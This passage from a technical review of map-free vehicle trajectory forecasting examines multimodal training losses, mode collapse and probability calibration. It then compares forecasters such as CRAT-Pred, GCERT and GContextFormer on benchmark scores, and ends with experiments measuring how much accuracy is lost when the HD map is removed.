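| A (target) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (1, 0) |
| B (slowing ahead) | (1, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (0, 1) |
| C (parked) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (−1, 0) |

The score for B is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Dividing by the square root of the list length stops long lists from producing huge scores. The softmax function then raises $e$ to each result and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The weight for B is 16.9 / (4.1 + 16.9 + 2.0) = 0.73. The output for A is 0.18 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (−1, 0) = (0.09, 0.73), which comes mostly from B.

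If B turned off the road and its key became (0, 1), like C's, the weights would change to 0.50 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. Training sets the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, without labels for which vehicles matter.

### Why the modes collapse

Each recorded case contains one future, although several were possible, and a forecaster has to learn several modes from such data. The obvious loss compares every mode with what happened and averages the errors:

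$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^k \rVert^2.$$

This fails because the terms are independent. Each mode is optimised as if it were the only forecast, so all six would end at the mean of the possible outcomes, a problem called mode collapse. In the junction example, that mean is (22.5, 6) m, midway between the straight-on endpoint at (30, 0) m and the left-turn endpoint at (15, 12) m.

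The usual probabilistic alternative treats the forecast as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one around each mode. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi^k \prod_{t=1}^{T_f} \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{y}_t;\, \hat{\mathbf{y}}_t^k, \Sigma_t^k).$$

The loss is low if at least one mode with a reasonable probability is centred near the true path, so the other modes can cover other futures. However, training corrects each mode in proportion to its share of the likelihood, and modes that start close together get nearly equal shares.

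In an example that considers only endpoints, two modes start at (22, 6) and (23, 6), each with probability one half and a fixed spread of 10 m. A car that goes straight contributes 52% to the nearer mode and 48% to the other, and a car that turns left contributes the reverse. Moving each mode to the average of the outcomes, weighted by these shares, reduces the distance between the modes from 1 m to 0.7 m, and repeating the step brings them together at the midpoint. Here, the modes would separate only if the spread were below 9.6 m.

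Real forecasting models also learn the spread, but Wu and colleagues report that direct training often still produces nearly identical paths. Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019) had the same problem in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, even when they trained the means first, then the spreads, and then everything together.

### Winner-takes-all training

Winner-takes-all training corrects only the path closest to what happened:

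$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WTA}} = \min_k \lVert \mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^k \rVert^2.$$

With the same two starting modes, a car that goes straight now moves only the mode at (23, 6), and a car that turns left moves only the mode at (22, 6), so the modes end at the two real outcomes. Wu and colleagues show that this closely matches k-means, the procedure that ProMo-CoOp uses to group its training paths. Each mode settles at the average of the futures for which it is the closest mode. With two modes and three exits, one mode would therefore still average two of the exits. Winner-takes-all training suits the benchmarks because minADE and minFDE also score only the closest path.

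Its weakness is that a mode that never wins is never updated. If the example had a third mode starting at (40, 0), that mode would be 10 m from the straight-on endpoint, but the mode at (23, 6) is 9.2 m away and would win. The third mode would stay at (40, 0), and the planner would receive a path that no driver takes. Makansi and colleagues illustrate a worse case with eight modes and three outcomes. One mode reaches an outcome, another settles halfway between the other two outcomes, and the remaining six never move.

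One remedy, relaxed winner-takes-all, corrects all the losing modes slightly, but this pulls the idle modes to the middle of the outcomes and creates a spurious mode there (*Hierarchical Light Transformer Ensembles for Multimodal Trajectory Forecasting*, 2024). Makansi and colleagues instead correct all the modes at first, then only the best few, and finally only the winner. *Divide-and-Conquer for Lane-Aware Diverse Trajectory Prediction* (2021) starts by fitting every mode to all the data, then splits the modes into smaller and smaller groups. Idle modes do not always appear, and *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (2023) found no collapse in its audio experiments. It suggests checking by counting how often each mode wins on held-out data.

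Xu, Letzelter and colleagues (2024) observe in *Annealed Winner-Takes-All for Motion Forecasting* that some forecasters compensate by training many modes, often 64. They then use the modes' probabilities to choose which to keep, and discard most of them before passing the forecast on.

### Why the probabilities can mislead

The winner-takes-all loss contains no probabilities. Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, note that on its own it treats all modes as equally likely. The standard fix is to add a second output, trained to predict which mode will have the lowest error. The recent forecaster *Recall to Predict* (2026) still combines this output with the winner-takes-all loss.

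At best, this output estimates how often each mode is the closest one, not how likely each manoeuvre is. Suppose a car goes straight with probability 0.7 and turns with probability 0.3. If five of the six modes cover going straight at different speeds, with probability 0.14 each, and the sixth covers the turn, with probability 0.3, the turn ranks first even though every mode's probability is correct. A planner that kept only the top-ranked path would prepare for the less likely manoeuvre.

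Wu and colleagues measured the effect on forecasters that use HD maps. On nuScenes, a forecaster called Wayformer produced 64 modes, which the team reduced to five. Keeping the five most probable gave a minFDE of 8.29 m. Merging nearby modes into five groups, with the paths weighted by their probabilities, gave 3.05 m, almost as good as the 2.98 m from a network trained with only five modes. The 64 paths were therefore useful, but ranking them by probability worked poorly.

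The team also retrained the probabilities, dividing the credit for each case among all the modes near the true path instead of giving it all to the closest one. That cut the error from 8.29 m to 5.70 m. On the Waymo data, the same step reduced Wayformer's error only from 10.99 m to 10.37 m, and its miss rate rose.

The probability a network assigns to an individual mode can also be wrong, because the network may be overconfident or the traffic may differ from its training data. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) finds that researchers have studied calibration far less than other aspects of uncertainty, and that current systems often underestimate uncertainty in novel or interactive situations.

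Forecasters that draw random sample paths, such as Social GAN, have a related bias if they are trained with a variety loss, which corrects only the best sample. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, proved that with many samples, a forecaster trained this way learns a probability density roughly proportional to the square root of the true one. If one future is nine times as dense as another, the forecaster makes it only about three times as dense, so rare futures get too much weight.

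### How CRAT-Pred trains its modes

Schmidt and colleagues do not predict probabilities for the possible paths. They first train the whole network with one decoder for 36 passes through the data, then freeze all of it, add five new decoders, and train those by winner-takes-all for another 36 passes. They argue that a planner must know the most probable path and that the probabilities of the others matter less, though they say this depends on the planner.

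Training one decoder first protects the main forecast, but it has drawbacks. The output identifies the first decoder's path but not its probability, so a planner can't distinguish a 90% chance from a 40% one. The label "most probable" can also be wrong, because the first decoder minimises an average error and its path can fall between the options when drivers split almost evenly. The five later decoders have to work with features that the network learned for a single path.

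### CRAT-Pred's scores

On the Argoverse 1 test set, CRAT-Pred's single path had a final error of 4.06 m and a miss rate of 63%, compared with 7.89 m and 83% for constant velocity. Argoverse's own LSTM baseline had a final error of 4.97 m using only the target's track and 4.95 m with information about neighbours added, so the extra information did not help much by itself. With six paths, CRAT-Pred had a minADE of 1.06 m, a minFDE of 1.90 m and a miss rate of 26%.

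Schmidt and colleagues also compared CRAT-Pred on the validation set with map-based forecasters retrained without their maps. CRAT-Pred had 514,920 parameters, about half as many as LaneGCN, and the lowest single-path average error, 1.41 m against LaneGCN's 1.58 m. LaneGCN did better with six paths, with a minFDE of 1.29 m against CRAT-Pred's 1.44 m. The frozen first stage may be part of the reason, but they did not test joint training.

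CRAT-Pred reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, only for the attention layer. Without that layer, the network had 448,872 parameters, its six-path minFDE rose from 1.44 to 1.47 m, and its miss rate rose from 17% to 19%, so the layer helps a little. Since the graph convolution stayed in place, the test does not measure how much the neighbours contribute overall.

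### What the attention weights show

Schmidt and colleagues make the larger claim that the attention weights measure how strongly vehicles interact. To test it, they reduced each scene to the target and up to nine other vehicles. One version kept the vehicles with the highest attention weights, and the other kept the nearest vehicles. They then trained LaneGCN on each version, so that CRAT-Pred was not used to evaluate its own selections.

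Selecting vehicles by attention gave lower errors than selecting the nearest ones, whatever the number selected. With five, seven or nine vehicles selected by attention, LaneGCN had lower distance errors than with the full scenes, which average more than 15 vehicles. In one example, the attention weights identified a car that was following the same route as the target and that the nearest-vehicle rule left out.

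This is good evidence that, on average, the weights pick out vehicles that are useful for forecasting. It is weaker evidence that the weights measure interaction, because a vehicle can be useful without affecting the target's driver. For example, a car that has just driven round the next bend shows where the road goes, which helps a model that has no map. Choosing vehicles by distance is also a weak baseline, since the nearest vehicle may be parked or behind the target.

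Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give a reason for caution about such claims in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. They measured how much each input contributed to the forecasts of leading methods of the time. On standard benchmarks, the methods used only the target's own past, although they made some use of other agents on a task with richer interactions. The study predates CRAT-Pred, so it does not directly contradict the LaneGCN experiment, but it shows that a network with an interaction module may not use it.

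### Later position-only designs

Xiang, Zhang and Nan (2023), in *A Fast and Map-Free Model for Trajectory Prediction in Traffics*, kept the LSTM, the graph and attention but arranged them differently. Their first stage encodes each vehicle alone, with attention over its time steps. The second stage relates the vehicles to each other, using the differences in their headings as well as their positions. Handling time and vehicles separately reduces computation: with 15 vehicles and 20 steps, attention over everything at once compares 90,000 pairs, while separate layers compare at most 10,500.

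They also train all six modes together by winner-takes-all, with a probability for each. The target probabilities depend on each mode's distance from the true path, so a mode that comes close gets some probability even if it isn't the closest.

Their six-path minFDE on the test set was 1.59 m, 16% below CRAT-Pred's. On the same graphics card, a forecast took 28 milliseconds, against 178 for CRAT-Pred. Removing the module that relates vehicles in space raised the validation minFDE from 1.18 to 1.61 m, a much larger effect than CRAT-Pred's attention layer had. But removing a module also shrinks the network, so the higher error may not come only from missing neighbours. A cleaner test would keep the network the same and delete the neighbours from its input.

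*MFTraj* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds features meant to describe driving behaviour. It links nearby vehicles in a graph and computes six measures of how central each vehicle is, along with how fast those measures change. A graph convolution of the same family as CRAT-Pred's then combines these features with positions. Removing the behaviour features raised the final error from 3.51 to 3.85 m. The model has about 1.96 million parameters, nearly four times as many as CRAT-Pred.

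MFTraj's tables use the names minADE and minFDE, but the values are for a single path, as the figures they list for older forecasters show. Its minADE of 1.59 m is therefore not comparable to the six-path minFDE of 1.59 m that Xiang and colleagues report. The table below groups the Argoverse 1 test scores by the number of paths.

| Forecaster | Paths | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
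| LSTM, target's track only (2019) | 1 | 2.15 | 4.97 | 75% |
| CRAT-Pred (2022) | 1 | 1.82 | 4.06 | 63% |
| *MFTraj* (2024) | 1 | 1.59 | 3.51 | 55% |
| CRAT-Pred (2022) | 6 | 1.06 | 1.90 | 26% |
| HiVT-64 with its map input removed (2022) | 6 | 0.96 | 1.69 | 23% |
| Xiang and colleagues (2023) | 6 | 0.93 | 1.59 | 21% |

HiVT-64, a forecaster designed to use maps, had already achieved much of the six-path improvement over CRAT-Pred when run without one. A 2025 forecaster, covered in the next section, has since improved on all these scores.

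Liao and colleagues also tested incomplete tracks by deleting 10 of the 20 observed positions and filling the gaps by linear interpolation. The final error rose from 3.51 to 3.96 m, still below CRAT-Pred's 4.06 m with complete tracks. Interpolation requires a known position on each side of a gap, so the result does not apply to a car that the tracker has only just detected.

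## Inferring how vehicles will interact: a 2025 forecaster

CRAT-Pred describes a pair of vehicles by the offset between their present positions. Without lane connections, the same offset can fit different situations. A car 5 m behind the target and 4 m to its left may be in a lane that runs alongside the target's for the next kilometre, so that neither driver needs to react, or in the lane that the target is about to join, so that one of them has to make room.

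Xiong and colleagues try to tell such cases apart by guessing each vehicle's destination, then describing the pair by those two guesses. They released their forecaster in December 2025 and have since rebuilt it. An earlier version was titled *MoE-Enhanced Multi-Domain Feature Selection and Fusion for Fast Map-Free Trajectory Prediction*. The core of the November 2026 version is the Goal-Conditioned Expert-Routed Transformer (GCERT). A transformer is a network built from attention layers.

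### Trend and detail

The network first turns each vehicle's track into a list of features per time step, $\mathbf{h}_t$, and splits it into a smooth trend and a residual that holds the local detail:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{s}_t + \mathbf{d}_t.$$

For example, suppose the smoothing is a five-step moving average of raw positions and the tracker misplaces one position by 30 cm. At that step the trend shifts by 6 cm and the residual by the other 24 cm. The first moments of hard braking also end up partly in the residual, so the network keeps both parts, passes each through its own learned layer and adds the results. A causal attention layer, in which each time step draws only on itself and earlier steps, then summarises the track.

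### Relation experts

Three interaction layers follow. In outline, the message that reaches vehicle $i$ in each layer is

$$\mathbf{m}_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \sum_{m=1}^{5} w_{ij}^{m}\, E_m(\mathbf{h}_j, \mathbf{e}_{ij}).$$

The interaction score $\alpha_{ij}$ is an attention weight, as in CRAT-Pred, that sets how much neighbour $j$ counts. The link $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ holds the geometry of the pair. Each $E_m$ is a relation expert, a separate learned transformation, and the routing weights $w_{ij}^{m}$ set how the experts are mixed for each pair.

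The experts can transform neighbours differently, whereas plain attention applies the same transformation to every neighbour and changes only its weight. A car ahead in the same lane and a stationary car near the target's path may matter equally but constrain the driver differently. With experts, the two can have similar weights and still contribute different messages.

A second set of five, the state experts, updates the receiving vehicle's features after the messages arrive. To check whether their use varies with the manoeuvre, Xiong and colleagues sorted scenes into straight driving, left turns and right turns by the direction of the target's last true movement. In the final layer, one expert received 96% of the weight in straight driving. In left turns, that expert received 44% and another received 43%. The network learned to treat turning cars differently without being given the manoeuvre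 labels. These weights don't show that any expert specialises in left turns, and the paper doesn't claim that they do.

### Guessed goals and a merging pair

The first two layers use the vehicles' present positions. Before the third, the network predicts a goal for every vehicle, a single point that roughly forecasts its destination. It then updates the vehicles' features and the links between them. The simplest new geometric feature is the offset between two vehicles' goals, $\hat{\mathbf{g}}_j - \hat{\mathbf{g}}_i$, which is used alongside the offset between their present positions, $\mathbf{p}_j - \mathbf{p}_i$.

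For example, car M is on a slip road at (0, −4) m and car N is in the adjacent motorway lane at (−5, 0) m, with x measured along the road and y to the left. M travels at 21 m/s and N at 22 m/s, so at constant speed they cover 63 m and 66 m in three seconds.

| Situation | M | N | N relative to M | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | (0, −4) | (−5, 0) | 5 m behind, 4 m left | 6.4 m |
| Goals if M stays in its own lane | (63, −4) | (61, 0) | 2 m behind, 4 m left | 4.5 m |
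| Goals if M merges and N keeps its speed | (63, 0) | (61, 0) | 2 m behind, same lane | 2.0 m |
| Goals if M merges and N brakes at 2 m/s² | (63, 0) | (52, 0) | 11 m behind, same lane | 11.0 m |

The present offset is the same for all three pairs of goals. In the third row, the centres of the two cars would be 2 m apart in the same lane, which is impossible for cars 4 to 5 m long, so at least one driver will have to do something else. In the second row, the cars end up side by side. The final layer receives this difference directly and can use it to adjust the scores, the messages and the forecast.

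The goals add no evidence, however, because the network computes them from the same tracks as everything else. If two seconds of motion don't show whether the slip road is about to end, the goals don't either. They put a likely conflict into a form that the last layer can use easily. But if the network predicts that M will stay in its lane when M is about to merge, the last layer receives the harmless relation in the second row.

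Having only one goal per vehicle is another weakness. M might speed up and join ahead of N, reaching (72, 0), or brake and join behind it, reaching (54, 0). The midpoint is (63, 0), the goal in the third row. That goal implies a collision, although neither option involves one. This is the averaging problem from the junction example, but here it occurs inside the network. Xiong and colleagues list goal relations that differ between modes as future work.

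They also show what happens to the interaction scores in one recorded scene:

| Neighbour | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 (with goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, same direction | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Stationary vehicle | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Car behind | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The model gives the stationary vehicle little weight until the predicted goals are added. The paper cautiously suggests that the weight then rises because the vehicle's predicted goal lies close to the target's. The last layer gave the car ahead and the stationary vehicle similar scores but different mixtures of experts, as the design is meant to allow. However, this is a single scene, and the third layer also has its own learned parameters, so the goals may not have caused the increase.

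The scores also don't show whether the extra attention helped. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) measures each vehicle's effect with Shapley values, which average the change in accuracy from adding that vehicle to every combination of the others. Suppose a forecast's final error is 2.0 m with no neighbours, 1.4 m with car A, 2.2 m with car B and 1.5 m with both. Adding A reduces the error by 0.6 m without B and 0.7 m with B, so A's value is 0.65 m. B's value is −0.15 m, so B makes the forecast worse on average, even if it receives a lot of attention. The calculation needs the true future, so researchers can use it to check a forecaster afterwards, but a car can't use it to choose which neighbours to consider while driving.

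### Results on Argoverse

With six modes on the Argoverse 1 validation set, GCERT had a minADE of 0.72 m, a minFDE of 1.13 m and a miss rate of 12%. The table compares these results with those of other forecasters that ran without a map, including HSTI and MLB-Traj, both from 2025.

| Forecaster, validation set, six paths | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred (2022) | 0.85 | 1.44 | 17% |
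| HSTI (2025) | 0.80 | 1.35 | 16% |
| HiVT-64 with its map input removed (2022) | 0.77 | 1.25 | 14% |
| MLB-Traj (2025) | 0.77 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Xiong and colleagues, earlier version | 0.75 | 1.18 | 12% |
| Xiong and colleagues, GCERT | 0.72 | 1.13 | 12% |

The miss rate means that for about one target in eight, or roughly 4,700 validation cases, all six forecast endpoints were more than 2 m from the vehicle's actual position three seconds later. Two metres is more than half the width of a typical lane, so many of these misses may have put the vehicle in the wrong lane or left out its manoeuvre. For the other targets, at least one endpoint was within 2 m, but a planner has to act before it is clear which one.

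These validation scores are not comparable with the test scores in the previous section's table, because the test set is harder. CRAT-Pred's minFDE is almost half a metre higher on the test set than on the validation set. GCERT's validation minFDE is only about 5 cm lower than that of Xiang and colleagues' 2023 forecaster.

### What a difference of 3.5 cm can show

Goal prediction and the goal-based links are meant to separate merging from driving alongside. When Xiong and colleagues removed them, minFDE rose from 1.128 to 1.163 m, an average increase of 3.5 cm, or about 3%.

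A gap that small could come from chance, because two training runs of the same network start from different random numbers and end with slightly different scores. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) defines the real improvement as the expected difference between two models over many training runs, and notes that in language and image research the ranking of models can flip when researchers add new runs. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, warns against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between models trained once each.

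GCERT's gap is about ten times larger than that, and its other ablations give a rough idea of the noise. The team varied the number of relation and state experts:

| Relation experts | State experts | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.138 | 12.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.133 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.135 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.128 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 1.145 | 12.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 1.137 | 12.0% |
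| 6 | 6 | 1.146 | 12.0% |

The seven networks are nearly the same, and their scores span 1.8 cm. Removing the goals raises the error by about twice that, so the effect is probably real, but the differences among the seven are weak evidence about the best number of experts. Xiong and colleagues kept the setting with the lowest minFDE, 1.128 m, and compared the network without goals against that figure. Measured from the seven networks' average of 1.137 m, removing the goals adds 2.6 cm, which is a fairer estimate because it doesn't start from the luckiest run.

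The average may also hide a larger effect, because most targets in a three-second window may not be in conflict with anyone, and better pair relations can't help much with those. If the goals mattered for only 5% of targets, a gain of 3.5 cm averaged over all targets would mean an average gain of 70 cm for that 5%. A separate score for merging and crossing vehicles would show whether the effect is larger there. Makansi and colleagues found that how much other agents contribute to a forecast depends on the data. In one scene from a ball game, where a counterattack depended on the other players, those players and the ball contributed more to the forecast than the target's own past did.

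But the ablation doesn't establish that any of the gain comes from interaction, because it removes the goal prediction and the goal-based links together. Predicting a rough destination could improve the forecast of the target's path even on an empty street.

### A longer horizon and a campus road

GCERT's benchmark scores come from one dataset with a horizon of 3 seconds, but a car joining a motorway needs forecasts that reach further ahead. Xiong and colleagues had also tested the earlier version on nuScenes, with a horizon of 6 seconds. With five paths, its minFDE was 2.89 m and its miss rate was 51%. With ten paths, the miss rate fell to 39%. The two datasets differ in more than the horizon, so the longer forecast does not explain all of the increase in error.

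The earlier version filtered tracks by frequency instead of splitting them into trend and detail. A Fourier transform broke each track's features into slow and fast variations, each expert handled one band of frequencies, and a learned gate weighted the bands to suppress noise. An added "patch" loss compared short stretches of the forecast with the true path by direction, variability and average position. Removing any one of the five parts tested raised minFDE on nuScenes from 2.89 m to between 2.93 and 2.96 m, and the paper called the parts indispensable. The rebuilt forecaster has neither the frequency filter nor the patch loss, yet it is more accurate on Argoverse. Each part probably helped the network it belonged to, but other designs can do the same job.

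Comparisons across papers need even more care. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) point out in *STEP* that papers may score different parts of a dataset, and that such slight differences can have a large effect on the results. Ablations avoid this problem because one team trains and scores every version of the model.

Xiong and colleagues recorded tracks on campus roads with a lidar-equipped car and ran the rebuilt forecaster on them, with no training beyond Argoverse. They show two selected examples and give no average for the campus recordings. In one, the target was already turning, and the closest of six predicted endpoints was 0.22 m off. In the other, it drove nearly straight, and the error was 0.48 m. In both, the track already showed the manoeuvre under way, so neither example tests whether the network can predict a manoeuvre before it starts.

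### GContextFormer: matching candidate motions to the track

GContextFormer, released in November 2025, addresses a different weakness of forecasting without a map. Most recorded driving is straight, and map-free networks tend to predict straight paths even when the car has begun to turn or change lane. On one curved ramp, the paths predicted by an existing transformer called TUTR curved too little, and most of them crossed the ramp's left edge.

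The network starts from 100 typical motions, found by clustering recorded paths. It joins each motion to the target's observed track to make a candidate, then computes a weighted average of all the candidates, called the global context $\mathbf{G}$. It adds $\mathbf{G}$ to every candidate's query and key, so that it evaluates them all against the same summary of the scene.

The weights in that average come from a modified form of attention. Ordinary attention multiplies a query by a key, so candidates with large feature values can dominate. GContextFormer adds them and limits the result:

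$$\alpha_k = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \tanh(q_{k,j} + r_{k,j})\right),$$

where $\mathbf{q}_k$ and $\mathbf{r}_k$ are the query and key of candidate $k$. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. With $d = 32$, no score can leave the range from −5.7 to 5.7. That is a loose limit, since it still allows one candidate about 80,000 times the weight of another, so the formula alone does not guarantee that turns get a fair share.

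A second stage adds information about neighbours within 30 m. One attention step relates each candidate to each neighbour separately. Another repeats this after adding a summary of all the neighbours to the candidate. A learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1 blends the two outputs as $g\,\mathbf{O}^{\text{std}} + (1-g)\,\mathbf{O}^{\text{enh}}$.

The data are drone recordings of eight motorway ramps, where vehicles leave or join a three-lane road. The forecaster observes 3.2 seconds and forecasts 4.8, and the scores use the best of 20 paths. Averaged over the ramps:

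| Version | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUTR (baseline) | 0.69 | 1.50 | 24% |
| With the new neighbour stage only | 0.71 | 1.52 | 24% |
| With the new candidate stage only | 0.65 | 1.27 | 18% |
| GContextFormer (both) | 0.63 | 1.25 | 18% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from matching candidates to the track. The neighbour stage did not help by itself, and adding it to the matching stage reduced minFDE by 2 cm. On the worst fifth of cases, the average minFDE fell from 3.95 to 3.38 m. The results also vary between ramps. On the eighth ramp, where vehicles merge across a widening section, GContextFormer's minFDE was 1.77 m, compared with 1.33 m for Social-STGCNN, an older graph network.

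The test vehicles drove the same eight ramps as the training vehicles, but at a later time. The 100 typical motions could therefore reflect the shapes of those ramps. ProMo-CoOp raises the same concern because it used a single simulated town. Testing on a ramp absent from training would show how much of the gain carries over.

GContextFormer's minFDE of 1.25 m cannot be compared directly with GCERT's 1.13 m. GContextFormer makes 20 attempts instead of GCERT's 6, which lowers its error, and forecasts 1.8 seconds further ahead, which raises it. It also observes a longer track, recorded from a drone instead of a moving car. The two papers compute minADE differently and share no baseline for converting one set of scores into the other.

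Xiong and colleagues expect their forecaster to predict off-road paths more often on large unmarked roundabouts and on diverging ramps with no earlier vehicle's track to follow. Several of the drone sites are diverging ramps, so running GCERT on those recordings, with the same number of predicted paths and the same time horizon as GContextFormer, would test both designs where forecasting without a map is hardest.

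## What forecasters lose when the map is removed

Position-only forecasters have improved a good deal since CRAT-Pred, but their scores alone don't show how much accuracy they lose without a map. The most direct way to measure the loss is to remove the HD map from a forecaster designed to use one and retrain it. Without retraining, the test would exaggerate the loss, as it did when QCNet's tracks were removed.

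### The same forecaster with and without its map

Researchers have tested three forecasters on Argoverse 1 with the map removed. Each normally uses the map in a different way. LaneGCN builds a graph of lane segments and passes information between lanes and vehicles in both directions. *HiVT* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) uses an attention step that relates each vehicle to the lane segments within 50 m. *TPCN* (Ye, Cao and Chen, 2021) treats past positions and points along the lane centrelines as one cloud of points. Without the map, all three become position-only forecasters that use the tracks of the target and its neighbours.

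| Forecaster (validation set, six paths) | minADE with map | minADE without | minFDE with map | minFDE without | Rise in minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.71 m | 0.79 m | 1.08 m | 1.29 m | 19% |
| HiVT-64 | 0.69 m | 0.77 m | 1.04 m | 1.25 m | 20% |
| TPCN | 0.73 m | 0.82 m | 1.15 m | 1.32 m | 15% |

The LaneGCN figures come from Xiong and colleagues, and the others come from the original papers. Xiong and colleagues list TPCN's no-map distances, 0.82 and 1.32 m, in both its with-map and no-map rows, and conclude that GCERT has much lower errors than TPCN with its map. In the original papers, the two perform almost equally. GCERT's minFDE is 1.13 m and TPCN's is 1.15 m, while TPCN misses slightly less often.

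The three losses are similar, between 17 and 21 cm at the endpoint. The miss rate rose from 10% to 14% for HiVT-64 and from 11% to 15% for TPCN. Schmidt, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction*, retrained LaneGCN and found the same rise, from 10% to 14%, with distances within a centimetre of those in the table. A rise of four percentage points is about 1,600 more misses in the 39,472 validation cases, over a third more than with a map.

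Zhou and colleagues also removed other parts of HiVT-64, one at a time. The complete model's minFDE was 1.04 m. It rose to 1.07 m without the module that relates each vehicle to its close neighbours, 1.13 m without the one that relates vehicles across the whole scene, 1.25 m without the map's lanes, and 1.56 m without the module that follows vehicles through time. Removing the lanes therefore increased the error more than removing either interaction module, though they did not remove both interaction modules at once.

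TPCN's results suggest that the map and the neighbours provide some of the same information. With the map but no neighbours, its minFDE was 1.29 m, about the same as with neighbours but no map. With neither, it was 3.54 m. The last figure probably exaggerates the overlap, because the network without either input made poor use of the target's own track. Its error on the validation set was higher than the 3.29 m that copying the most similar recorded tracks gives on the harder test set.

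### The best scores with and without a map

Retraining an old design without its map may understate how well position-only forecasting can work, since designs made for the task can do better. The table compares those designs with HiVT with its map, using the scores in Zhou and colleagues' own paper.

| Forecaster | Input | Validation minFDE | Validation miss rate | Test minFDE | Test miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
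| HiVT-64 without its map | Positions | 1.25 m | 14% | 1.69 m | 23% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Positions | 1.18 m | 12% | 1.59 m | 21% |
| GCERT | Positions | 1.13 m | 12% | – | – |
| HiVT-64 | Positions and HD map | 1.04 m | 10% | 1.24 m | 14% |
| HiVT-128 | Positions and HD map | 0.96 m | 9% | 1.17 m | 13% |

On the validation set, GCERT recovers more than half of the accuracy HiVT-64 lost when its map was removed. It is still 17 cm behind the larger, map-based HiVT-128, which has a lower final error than every map-based forecaster in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. That comparison includes HiVT-64 without its map but neither version with it. HiVT appeared in 2022, so comparing against it favors the position-only side. The best position-only forecaster of 2026 has about the same final error as map-based TPCN had in 2021.

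The gap is wider on the test set, for which Xiong and colleagues give no GCERT score. On that set, the position-only forecaster of Xiang and colleagues is 42 cm behind HiVT-128 and misses one target in five, while HiVT-128 misses one in eight. Removing its map also worsens HiVT-64's forecasts about twice as much on the test set as on the validation set.

### Turns and longer horizons

On a straight road, a car's track already shows where it is going, so removing the map should mainly hurt forecasts for cars that turn or follow a bend. As with GCERT's predicted goals, an average over all targets may hide a larger effect on these few cars, so it would be useful to score them separately, with and without a map. None of the teams in this section published separate scores. Liao, Doshi and colleagues (2023) sorted scenes into straight roads, curves and intersections in *OSM vs HD Maps*, but only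 to choose examples for pictures.

Ye and colleagues divided the target vehicles in Argoverse into four speed bands. The two faster bands hold 43% of the validation targets and 14% of the test targets. Slow cars are more likely to be near a junction, where a map helps most, so one would expect forecasts without a map to lose more accuracy on the test set. This is only an inference, because the bands record speed and not turning.

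The evidence on forecast horizon is more direct. Liao and colleagues trained HiVT-128 on Argoverse 2, which has a 6-second horizon. Without an HD map, the model's minFDE rose from 1.88 m to 4.12 m and its miss rate from 28% to 47%. The final error more than doubled, whereas HiVT-64's rose by a fifth at 3 seconds. Argoverse 2 also over-represents vehicles that turn or change speed, so the longer horizon explains only part of the difference.

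Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, measured the effect at several horizons with one forecaster, built around a language model whose weights they left unchanged. Two small networks, one for the tracks and one for an image of the local HD map, convert their data into the kind of input the language model normally receives for words. A single linear layer turns the language model's output into a path. The team added the inputs one at a time and tested on nuScenes. The table shows the results with LLaMA3, an open-weight language model.

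| Input | Average error over 2 s | Over 4 s | Over 6 s | Final error at 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own track | 0.90 m | 1.92 m | 3.73 m | 7.95 m |
| With neighbours' tracks | 0.81 m | 1.81 m | 3.18 m | 7.30 m |
| With neighbours' tracks and HD map | 0.79 m | 1.70 m | 2.92 m | 6.56 m |

The map cut the average error by 2% over two seconds, 6% over four and 8% over six, and the final error by 10%. With the older LLaMA2, the map made the two-second forecast 5% worse but still improved the longer ones. This is what one would expect if momentum determines a vehicle's path for the next second or two and the road determines it after that. But the forecaster produces only one path, so the table can't show how much a map helps in forecasting several possible paths.

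### What positions cannot reveal

These experiments measure particular networks, and a better network might recover more. There is a limit, though, to how much any network can recover.

If two junctions produce exactly the same tracks but only one has a road to the left, a position-only forecaster must give the same forecast at both, however large it is and however much data it trains on. Its best forecast is the average of the futures at the two junctions, weighted by how often each road layout occurs among scenes with those tracks.

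Log-loss measures the disadvantage. A forecaster's log-loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and 2 bits if it was one quarter.

Let $S$ be the tracks of all the vehicles in view, $M$ the map and $Y$ the target's future. Let $p$ stand for the true frequencies and $q(Y \mid S)$ for the probabilities from a position-only forecaster. An ideal forecaster with a map outputs $p(Y \mid S, M)$. The difference between their expected losses is

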